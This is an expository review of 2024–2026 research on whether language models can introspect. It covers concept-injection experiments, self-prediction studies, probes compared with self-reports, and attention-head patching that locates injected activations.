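Much probing and patching would be unnecessary if a model could reliably describe what happens inside it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, suggest that researchers could then ask it about its beliefs and goals. But a model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal state, for example by inferring the answer from text that anyone could read.

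### What an outsider could work out

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lenient definition. A model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and the state helped to cause the description. One of their cases concerned temperature, a setting $T$ that controls how a model's logits $z_i$ become probabilities:

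$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

High temperatures produce stranger text because they make less likely tokens more likely to be chosen. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the model is about 55 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of $T = 0.5$, but only 2.7 times as likely at $T = 2$. After writing a sentence about elephants, a model appeared to identify correctly from the text whether its temperature was high or low.

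Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes the temperature of a sleeping person with a fever and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report the fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

They therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and enough computation could find out anything about the model's activations. Most experiments use a simpler comparison, where the outsider sees the same text as the model and tries to answer the same question.

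By that standard, the temperature reports fail. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and neither judgement beat guessing. Temperature is hard to detect because it takes effect only after the network computes its logits. A model could detect it by comparing the chosen tokens with its own predictions, but these models apparently didn't.

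### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing how well two models predicted the same behaviour. A typical question was what the second character of the model's answer would be if it continued "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right reply was "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Llama 3.1 70B trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama had nothing to go on except those examples, GPT-4o should have predicted it at least as well, since GPT-4o was the more capable model. The roles were then reversed. On types of prompt that neither model had seen in this training, the results were:

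| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself (%) | Accuracy when the other model predicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training data included no questions asking GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

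"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates itself by computing the answer it would give and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to compute internally before replying. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves for some short answers. When asked whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

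### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model might predict itself best without introspecting. Llama's predictions of what any model would write tend to match what Llama writes, because the same training produced both. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by including nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in their random starting weights.

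They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair they calculated the model's direct preference from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked each model which sentence was better and calculated a stated preference, $\Delta_{\text{stated}}$, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. For every two models $A$ and $B$, they then measured the correlation $r_{AB}$ between $A$'s stated preferences and $B$'s direct ones, including cases where $A$ and $B$ were the same model. In simplified form, the test is

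$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B]$$

where $[A = B]$ is 1 if a model is being compared with itself and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access, $\beta_2$ should be positive, because a model's statements should match its own preferences better than similarity alone would predict.

Neither the grammar experiment nor a second one, on choosing the likelier next word, showed any sign of such a bonus. The models handled the questions well enough to score above chance on grammar, but their stated and direct preferences agreed only weakly. Models seem to use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it.

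The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without special training, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose models that behaved differently, so it is unknown whether Llama would keep its 17-point lead against a near-twin. Even a tie would be hard to interpret, because the near-twin could predict Llama by simulating itself, which an ordinary observer can't do.

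### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to change a model's internal state without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and save the activation at one layer, on the token just before the reply.
2. Subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector $v$ that stands for bread.
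3. Start a new conversation. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply: $h' = h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions bread, and then identifies the thought correctly.

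Someone who reads only the conversation can't tell injection trials from control trials until the model replies. Concept injection is a form of steering, not activation patching.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. On 100 control trials, no standard Claude model reported an injected thought. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. With injections in later layers, it sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting anything unusual, or reported it only afterward. Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many, so 20% is close to a best case.

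An injected vector might make the model say yes more often. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and injection didn't increase the number of yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. So in one version, Lindsey let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

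The wording of the question strongly affected the results. When Opus 4.1 was given no explanation of the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised what was happening. Models with only pretraining had high false positive rates and showed no net ability to detect injections, so later training evidently matters too.

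In a separate experiment on intentions, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the word, the model more often said it had meant to say it, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on earlier activations, but the vector may just have made "bread" seem less out of place, without the model using any record of its intentions.

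### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a report demonstrates introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state it describes, and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned that sentence in training fails this test.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread and infers that something is wrong fails here.
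- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers a fact about its state before or while it reports it.

Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that is now the likeliest word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model recognised nothing until it had finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects a thought, since a tendency to say "love" doesn't lead directly to the answer "yes". A "yes" is indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate one directly.

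### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lindsey's measure of success requires a model to both notice an injected thought and name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in a much larger experiment with 821 concepts and two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At their best layers, Qwen noticed 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. Neither model correctly named more than 14% of the concepts at any layer. These rates cover only coherent answers, and the study accepted settings at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent.

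Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the injected concept. If noticing an injection gave the model some idea of its content, wrong guesses should be related to the concept, such as a musical word when "guitar" was injected. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", wrong guesses still tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

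Correct answers also came later. In four early layers, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones took from about 15 to about 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald think the model first detects that something has happened, and continued steering then sometimes makes it produce the right word. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the concept much less often. This experiment is less persuasive than the apple results, because that drop was clear only for injections at layer 50 and above, while the best evidence that Qwen was detecting its own state came from layers 20 to 35.

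Lederman and Mahowald's controls also showed that a "yes" can be weak evidence of introspection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At layer 30 and one of the higher injection strengths, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It said yes more often when asked about its own thoughts, and they base their case for introspection on this difference.

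Models may also detect more than they report. The logit lens applies the output matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which answer the model favours at that stage. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but fell again in the late layers.

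*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice among nine concepts rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The choices evidently carry some information about the injected concept, though perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering makes the injected word more probable even without recognition, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two.

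### Labels that the input gives away

Other experiments ask a model to predict measurements of its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines one by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). The experiment borrows from biofeedback, in which people learn to control something like their heart rate by watching a reading of it. Researchers run the model on a set of sentences, measure how far each activation lies along a chosen direction, and label each sentence high or low based on that value. They then show the model some of the labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones.

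The label may depend on something obvious in the sentence. One direction came from a probe that detects immoral actions, so a model could label the sentences correctly just by detecting which ones describe bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled labels, which gives a direction with no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell nearly to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

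That drop shows that the original scores needn't reflect access to the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks that access. Even a model that could read all of an activation's thousands of dimensions would have to infer from a limited number of examples which arbitrary direction the labels follow.

The other directions were those along which the activations vary most. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of the words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the model at predicting the labels, even though it had no access to the activations that the labels described.

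They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false statements that contradicted what they knew, for example that Rome is the capital of France. That study measured how strongly the activations favoured the known answer and the false one, sorted each measurement into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only the initial vectors for two names and none of the rest of the prompt:

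| Who predicts the group | Llama, known answer (%) | Llama, false answer (%) | Gemma, known answer (%) | Gemma, false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The classifiers had an advantage, because they were trained on a balanced selection of 450 examples and the models were given only 30. Even so, if the names alone predict the label this well, a model's success at the same task can't establish privileged access. Researchers need to report the accuracy of such an input-only classifier for any self-report test, just as they do for a probe.

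### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it tests privileged access, but object that "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it, but they don't alter its activations directly.

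| Trial | Did someone alter the activations? | Is something unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Suggestive prompt | No | Yes |

A model that detects injections specifically should report one only when a thought has been injected. Singh and colleagues first had models choose between an injected thought and no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B did well by the original standard, with few false positives on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also often labelled a suggestive prompt as an injected thought.

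With only two options, a model that noticed the strange prompt could not report this accurately, so the next version added a third, that the text had been manipulated. Llama now scored near chance and still leaned heavily towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result with two options and failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention, so it showed no detection ability that needed explaining.

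Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Their evidence is good for these open models but doesn't automatically extend to Claude, which they couldn't test because outsiders can't alter its activations. In a related experiment, Lindsey had injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. Opus 4.1 could often copy out the sentence correctly and, when asked, name the concept as well, so it didn't simply confuse the injection with text. However, Lindsey told the model there was a thought to name, and didn't ask it whether a strange state came from an injection or from the prompt.

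A model that confuses a prompt with an injection may still be able to monitor itself. A prompt about an obsession with bread also changes the activations, perhaps in a similar way to an injection. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model might represent its state correctly without knowing what caused it.

### Does noticing a change count as introspection?

Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues require what they call second-order computation, meaning that the report must rest on a representation of the internal state rather than the state itself. Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody would call that introspection.

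Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between ordinary and reflective computer programs. Both use the values in their memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For contrast, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds some threshold. If activations normally have a length of 100 and an injection adds a vector of length 50 at right angles, the new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$, so a threshold of 105 would catch the injection whatever concept it represented. The rule would be accurate and would respond directly to the internal change, but Singh and colleagues wouldn't call it self-monitoring.

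Claude's detections don't seem to depend on the injected vector's length alone. Lindsey also injected random vectors, and the model noticed none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiments. Even then it noticed only 9 in 100. This excludes a rule based only on length, but a slightly more complicated rule could respond to changes in certain directions without representing anything about the model's state.

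Lederman and Mahowald use a less demanding standard, counting the detection of an injection as a kind of introspection even if the model cannot identify what was injected. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which they read as saying that people do detect something unusual in their thinking and then make up an explanation. Lindsey's fourth criterion is similarly permissive, because the model may register only that a thought is unusual.

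The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", which has never had a settled meaning. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists connect introspection closely with consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Singh and colleagues say they object to the strong claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. They don't attribute that claim to Lindsey, whose definition is functional, but they think a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages that reading.

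If a model can report only that something in its internal state is odd, its reports might be useful as a warning, but they couldn't show researchers which goal or belief lay behind an answer. Binder and colleagues hoped to learn this by asking models.

Better self-reports can't show whether a model has a second-order process, because a simple detector could produce the same words. Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the model that the process behind the reports is separate from the one they describe, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) as a first step. Ablation could supply some of that evidence. If removing certain components stopped a model from detecting a "bread" injection but didn't change the injection's other effects on its text, those components would be good candidates for a monitoring mechanism.

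The latest review of these experiments, Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published by the research organisation Eleos AI on 4 December 2026, is sceptical. Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AI, so a "no" doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to detect the injection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models on which only their developers can run these experiments, and Shiller argues that researchers with that access must show that those models are different.

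## Whether location information from outside can replace self-knowledge, 2025–2026

"Location" here means a place in the text unless stated otherwise. Researchers who inject a vector know where they put it, so they can check whether the model names the right sentence or token. They can also find the location without asking the model, for instance by training a probe. If the probe is more reliable than the model's self-report, someone who oversees the model may not need the report. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model knows where the change was, and it isn't obvious that a model would know this even if someone told it the answer.

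### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned to location in *Detecting the Disturbance* because yes-or-no answers had misled them. They injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B while it processed a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They counted a trial as a detection if the injection had moved the model's preference towards "yes". By that measure, accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injections at layer 0.

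But the same injections also pushed the model towards "yes" when the question was "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The shift was 3.22 logits for factual questions like this one and 3.19 for the question about injections. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model had also preferred "no" by 3.96 logits before any injection, so it would still have answered "no" after the average shift of 3.19.

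A general push towards "yes" doesn't favour one sentence over another, so Hahami and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to choose:

1. Draw ten short, neutral sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", from a pool of 100 and number them.
2. Inject a concept vector at every token of one sentence, and leave the other nine alone.
3. Ask which sentence contains the injected thought. Begin the model's reply for it, up to the word "SENTENCE", and take the number with the highest logit as its answer.
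4. Repeat with the injection in each of the ten sentences. A model that always prefers "3" will then be right one time in ten.

The model did best with injections at layer 2, where it named the right sentence 88% of the time. With injections at layer 11 or later, it did no better than chance. In a related task, it correctly identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

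To find out how the information reaches the answer, Hahami and colleagues used five sentences and compared the model's attention with and without an injection at layer 2. In every trial, the attention of all 32 heads in layer 3 at the final token increased most towards the altered sentence. The correct answer emerged much more slowly across the layers. When they applied the logit lens at the final token, the correct number ranked first in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

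This experiment already compares an outside observer with the model. An observer who can run the model twice can find the altered sentence at layer 3 by subtracting one run's attention weights from the other's, without training a classifier. The model cannot do this because it has only the altered run.

### A probe against the model's own answer

Rubin and colleagues made their comparison on OLMo 3 32B, using a nine-sentence version of this task and a linear probe on the final token at layer 24. They set the injection strength to 4 times the length of a typical activation at the injection layer. The added vector represented a concept in half of the passages and had a random direction in the other half.

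| Model | Layer of injection | Probe (%) | Model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Guessing would give 11.1%. The released model's results are more informative than the early gap of 87 points, because a model at that early stage has probably not yet learned to follow such a question, while the released model clearly can answer it. The released model's gap is 9.5 points for layer 0 and 45.4 points for layer 6.

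The size of the gap therefore depends on the layer where the injection is made. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 and a strength of 4 because the released model answered best with those settings. Someone who had tested only one layer might have concluded that the model can nearly always locate injections (at layer 0) or that it mostly can't (at layer 6).

Part of the gap may exist because only the probe was trained on labelled trials. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained a small model to output that sentence's number. Rubin and colleagues cite this as evidence that targeted training can improve localisation.

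*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* makes a similar comparison, but tests whether models can detect a change rather than locate it. Eight models that weren't trained for this task did no better than chance. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 alterations and all 100 sham trials, although the directions were new to it. The other models' failure therefore doesn't mean that a language model can't learn to make these reports.

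### What an untrained network carries

A probe on OLMo 3 32B, before the model had any training, located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. As with the random networks in earlier probing studies, this can't be a sign of self-monitoring, because the network has learned nothing.

Rubin and colleagues also tested three networks with random weights on a list of sentences with no instructions or question. They injected random directions at layer 6 with a strength of 8. A probe immediately after the list identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, and a probe 256 tokens later identified it 21.5% of the time. Without an injection, these probes scored about 11%. When the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the change disappeared completely from the later activations, which shows that attention had carried it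 forward even though the networks were untrained.

These probes were fragile, however. The probes on the random networks scored between 20.6% and 28.9% when tested unchanged on new numbered sentences. When the researchers removed the sentence numbers from the same text, the scores fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved every token, so either change could have caused the drop.

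The result for the untrained network makes the model's 89.6% less meaningful. If the architecture alone carries a trace of the altered sentence to the final token, the model only has to learn to turn that trace into a number. Rubin and colleagues argue that it could do this without any broader ability to inspect its own computation. They also note that they didn't show the model uses the same features as the probe.

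### Supplying the location inside the model

A researcher can also insert location information into a model instead of reading it out. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, did this by patching attention heads in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their prompts listed ten candidate tokens with labels, usually the digits 0 to 9. The researchers injected a concept vector at one candidate or at none, and the model could answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, before the model had written anything from which it could infer an injection.

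The models located between 44.3% and 66.0% of injections, averaged over six ways of labelling the candidates. On prompts without an injection, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" nearly 90% of the time, but Llama did so only 62.8% of the time. The researchers had kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, so the concepts were not typical.

To find the heads that carry the location, Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the final token of a run with an injection with its output from a clean run. Most replacements made almost no difference. In each model, replacing one or two heads in a single later layer caused the largest drops in accuracy, and the researchers call these router heads. After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers forced all of this attention onto the token after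 a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate in 63.2% of trials, Llama in 70.0% and Gemma in 36.0%.

They found a second group by training a mask to select 32 heads in the middle layers. Patching these heads changes how often the model names any position at all, so Zou and colleagues call them gate heads. The table shows how often each model answered "none" after an injection, in per cent:

| Heads patched in a run with an injection | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
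|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Gate heads from a clean run, router heads from a run with an injection | 76.3 | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| Both groups from a clean run | 83.4 | 61.4 | 79.4 |

Resetting the gate heads made the models answer "none" far more often, even when the router heads still carried a location. Supplying the router outputs made a difference of only 6 to 8 points. The location also had little effect in a clean run: when given router outputs from a run with an injection, Qwen named a position in 14.1% of trials, up from 10.6%, while Gemma's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.8%.

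Next, Zou and colleagues gave the two groups conflicting information. In a clean run, they patched in gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another. The models then gave these answers, in per cent of trials:

| Position named | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the router outputs | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.1 |
| Source of the gate outputs | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
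| Each other position, on average | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

When the model named a position, it usually followed the router heads. Llama was less precise than the single-position percentages suggest, because the other eight positions together made up about a third of all trials. Llama also often named a position on clean prompts.

In these runs, nobody had altered any of the ten candidates. The model named a position because the researchers had patched in signals from other runs. Location information can therefore lead the model to confidently report a change that didn't happen.

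The evidence for this division of labour comes from patching and has the usual weaknesses. The researchers trained the mask to find heads with the same effect they then measured. Random sets of heads from the same layers did have smaller effects, and heads chosen with digit labels also worked with letters and number words. But the mask trained to switch reports on and the mask trained to switch them off shared only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. A single fixed gate should have produced more overlap, although self-repair or redundant heads might explain the difference. The gate heads might also govern the choice between "none" and a label in tasks unrelated to introspection. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that both groups of heads can affect how often the model reports a position, so their roles are not completely separate.

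### Why random directions give conflicting results

Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same length as their concept vectors. The models located almost none of them, and named positions about as often as without an injection, or less often. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of an injection and not just its presence. However, Rubin and colleagues' model located random directions well above chance.

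In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) obtained still higher scores with disturbances that have no meaning. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, and either added random noise or used dropout, which here sets random entries of a vector to zero and enlarges the rest.

| Study | Where the random change was | Choices | Model's accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
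|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Every token of a sentence, at layer 6 | Nine sentences | 32.6 | 11.1 |
| Zou and colleagues | One token, at one layer | Ten tokens or "none" | 0.8, 6.7 and 0.0 | See below |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Every token of a sentence, at every layer | Two sentences | About 80 to 100 at high enough strengths | 50 |

In the two studies that used sentences, the model had to choose one, so even a weak trace could raise its accuracy. Zou and colleagues let their models answer "none", which they usually did. Answering "none" every time would give a rate of 0%, so a rate below 10% is not evidence that the models lacked information about the location.

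Accuracy among the trials in which a model named a position is a fairer measure. Qwen named a position in 3.37% of these trials and was right in 0.84%, so a quarter of its reports were correct. Llama named one in 24.90% and was right in 6.71%, so 27% of its reports were correct. Gemma's reports were never correct. Each direction was injected at all ten positions equally often, so reports unrelated to the injection would have been right 10% of the time. Random directions therefore left some usable information about location in two of the three models, although it rarely led them to report anything. Zou and colleagues' conclusion holds for whether a model reports a change, but it is too strong for whether a model can identify where the change was made.

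Models can report a change even when it doesn't correspond to a meaningful concept. Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. When it hadn't, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise levels tested, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. In the two-sentence task, the noise hadn't simply drawn the models towards the altered sentence, because at the same strengths they could still identify which of two sentences was about animals, for example, at least 95% of the time.

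The studies probably disagree in large part because they differ in how widely the disturbance spreads and whether the model may answer "none". They also used different models and disturbance strengths, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Rubin and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison within one model. With injections at layer 6, the model located 42.8% of concept vectors and 32.6% of random directions, while the probe located 86.1% and 80.2%. Both located concept vectors somewhat more often, but the probe led by more than 40 percentage points on either kind of vector.

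### Telling the model how introspection could work

A researcher can also give a model information in words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states. The document described how later tokens can read the keys and values stored for earlier ones, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on concept injection.

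The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The document raised the average probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9% and caused few extra false positives.

The document was the same with and without an injection, so the model couldn't learn from it whether an injection had taken place. The document must have changed how the model used information already in its activations. It gave a general account of where information flows in a transformer, whereas a probe's output would give the model the answer for the particular trial.

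It isn't clear, though, that the model learned anything about its own mechanism from the document. The text begins by telling the model that it is wrong to think it can't introspect, so part of the effect could come from permission to say yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested other documents and other descriptions of the experiment, and measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

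- When the prompt correctly said that the researchers inject concepts into activations, the document raised accuracy from about 50% to 70%. A cheerful text about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology helped less, so neither tone nor topic explains the whole gain.
- When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, accuracy with the document was 84%. The model evidently didn't need a correct description of what they had done.
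- When the prompt only asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, accuracy was 68% without a document and 84% with meaningless filler text in Latin. The model could answer this vaguer question from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without noticing that anyone had interfered.

Larger models responded differently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy with the document, but other documents helped it about as much. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, even though its account of introspection was correct. The model's probability of answering "yes" rose to 97% without an injection and, judging from the accuracy, was only about 73% with one.

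The experiment shows that results from an ordinary prompt can greatly understate what a model can report. It doesn't support the idea that what models lack in general is an explanation of the mechanism.

### Training a model on patching results

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of outside methods as training data. In one task, a model had to predict whether a patch would change the answer to a prompt and, if so, what the new answer would be. For example, if the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the researchers patch in activations from "Rome is the capital of" at the token "Paris", the answer might change to "Italy".

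The model that makes the prediction, called the explainer, receives the prompt, the token and the layers involved. It also receives the patched-in activation, which the researchers insert as though it were the initial vector of a word. Location thus has both senses here, a token in the text and a group of layers in the network. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict patches in themselves and in each other, and also trained versions without the activation. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right, in per cent:

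| Model that receives the patch | Predicted by itself | By itself, without the activation | By the other model | By itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 3.2 |

The models described the effects of a patch much better after training, so running the computation themselves was not enough to let them describe it. After training, Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. This advantage can't come only from Qwen being better at the task, because Llama also predicted itself better than Qwen did.

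Qwen was still right 59.9% of the time without the activation, while Llama was right only 54.1% of the time with it. Much of a model's advantage in predicting itself must therefore come from something other than reading the activation. For example, a model might be especially good at predicting its own usual answer to the prompt.

Removing the location labels hardly changed Qwen's score, which was 65.0% without the layer labels and 63.9% without the token label. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can work out the location for itself. They trained Llama to name the token and the layers from the prompt and the activation, and it was right 98.7% of the time. But Llama received the activation as an input, as a probe does, so the result doesn't show that Llama can find the location of a change during its own processing.

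### Similar activations as a rival explanation

Li and colleagues interpret each model's advantage at explaining itself as privileged access. A simpler explanation is that a model interprets activations more easily when they resemble its own. Their second task, which provides a test of this, had explainers describe what kind of text activates directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 by how well they matched reference descriptions. They also tested the explainers on ordinary activations, scoring each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation pattern would be strong.

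| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations (%) | Score on features | Score on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 21.5 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with the same architecture, did as well as the target on both measures. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored much higher than the target, 57.1 against 43.5. So a model has no special advantage over a closely related model in this task.

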